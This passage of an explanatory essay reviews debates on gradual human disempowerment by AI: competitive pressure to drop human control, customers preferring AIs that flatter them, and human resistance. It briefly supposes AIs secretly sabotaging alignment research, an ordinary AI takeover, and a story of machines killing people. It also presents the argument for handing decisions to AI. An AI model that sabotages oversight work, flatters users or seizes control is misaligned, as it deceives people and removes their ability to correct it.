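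The essay's strongest objection is that, if alignment works, leaders can ask a truthful superintelligence where their decisions are leading, and it will warn them if they are heading for disaster. A few dozen people lead the most important countries and AI companies, and they have an obvious interest in listening. They could also cooperate, since they deal with one another repeatedly. A country that broke an agreement to slow down would gain for a while, but the others could then break it too, and that prospect might deter it.

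Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument reply that leaders have less freedom than this objection assumes. A chief executive who learns that automation is making humanity powerless still answers to shareholders. If she acts on the warning, they may replace her with someone who won't. The AI's advice could also be hard to use. An honest AI might tell a citizen that only radical reform of the government would help, then refuse to help him organise it because its rules forbid undermining the state.

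Defenders also imagine two teams in a contest that only the more powerful one survives. One team asks its AI to make it as powerful as possible, while the other asks for the same but requires that its humans stay in charge. The team without this condition should win, though its humans may not be running it by then. How much this matters depends on how much the condition slows a team down and whether the loser disappears. Two countries with strong defences could both survive even if one grew a little more slowly because it kept human ministers.

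Another objection is that the process needs AI to stay somewhat misaligned for years, which may not be stable. Millions of AIs would be working on alignment, faster than any human researcher. They would probably improve it if they were reasonably trustworthy, but if they were secretly sabotaging the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. A commenter on *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* similarly argues that gradual disempowerment is the kind of problem corrigibility would solve. Writers define the term differently, but a corrigible AI is roughly one that helps people notice and correct its mistakes.

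*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* then tries to make the opposing case as strong as possible and finds it more convincing than expected. In this version, about 20 leading AI companies are spread across several competing regions. Customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down long-term risks. Companies that still sell truthful AIs have trouble proving that theirs are better, because the others are just as accurate about anything a customer can check. People who profit from the handover adopt beliefs that excuse it. Some decide they don't care what happens in 20 years, and others decide that making paperclips for an AI that wants them is as good a use of resources as any. The cautious minority starts fewer companies and owns a smaller share of the economy each year.

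Truthful AI therefore helps only if enough people want to hear the truth from it. A head of government would probably want to know whether he was about to lose everything. It is less clear that he would ask early enough, while the answer still depended on slow trends and his own position looked stronger than ever.

The essay also argues that handing decisions to AI isn't necessarily bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and the essay compares letting them overrule a much wiser, well-aligned AI to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. On this view, people might get more of what they want by leaving more decisions to the AI. But they would have to be sure it was aligned before they gave up the means of correcting it.

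### Whether people would pull back

Because the change is gradual, people might have time to understand it and respond, perhaps with help from AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* therefore suggests leaving much of the work until the problem is clearer. Waiting is risky if wages rise until shortly before they collapse, or if Christiano is right that mass delegation eventually can't be undone.

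*Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment underestimate how much people would fight back. It criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it, so that in their account society moves towards disaster with little opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do mention protest and revolution, but they expect automated security forces to be able to contain both.

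Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. These revolts show that people may resist when machines threaten their livelihoods. They are weaker evidence that resistance works, since Jedlička says their direct impact was often short-lived. He thinks today's workers may do better because many of those at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise.

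Some people have already begun to resist. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes against the development of more powerful AI and attempts to sabotage it by corrupting training data. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI, among other things. Jedlička thinks the protests are still too small to stop AI from spreading, but that they could grow if people angry about AI-enabled surveillance, censorship or disinformation joined them.

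People are also adopting AI in some of the ways the gradual account predicts. Kulveit and colleagues point to romantic chatbots, AI systems that draft contracts, and the growing number of users who describe an AI as a close friend. But a lawyer who saves an hour on a contract has given up very little control and can go back to writing her own. Her case would be more worrying if the firm had stopped training junior lawyers and nobody else there knew how to draft a contract.

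Countries may also respond differently. Jedlička expects the European Union's social protections to soften job losses, and the Chinese government to keep tighter control over how companies use AI. Both could make a single worldwide handover less likely. Christiano would answer that countries that slow down fall behind, but falling behind takes time, and a country poorer than its neighbours can still be a working example of another way to live.

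Jedlička thinks the most serious disruption might come from people's expectations of advanced AI, before the technology arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a sound bank to fail all withdraw their money and cause it to fail. People who expected to lose their jobs and their votes might likewise revolt while they still had both. He imagines a conflict between people whose living depends on AI companies and people the companies have put out of work.

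Such a revolt could save human control, but it could also make a peaceful process violent. Timing would matter a great deal. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, people turn to violence only after robots outnumber them and produce almost everything, and the machines kill them quickly. A few years earlier, the same people would have faced human police officers, some of whom might have feared for their own jobs.
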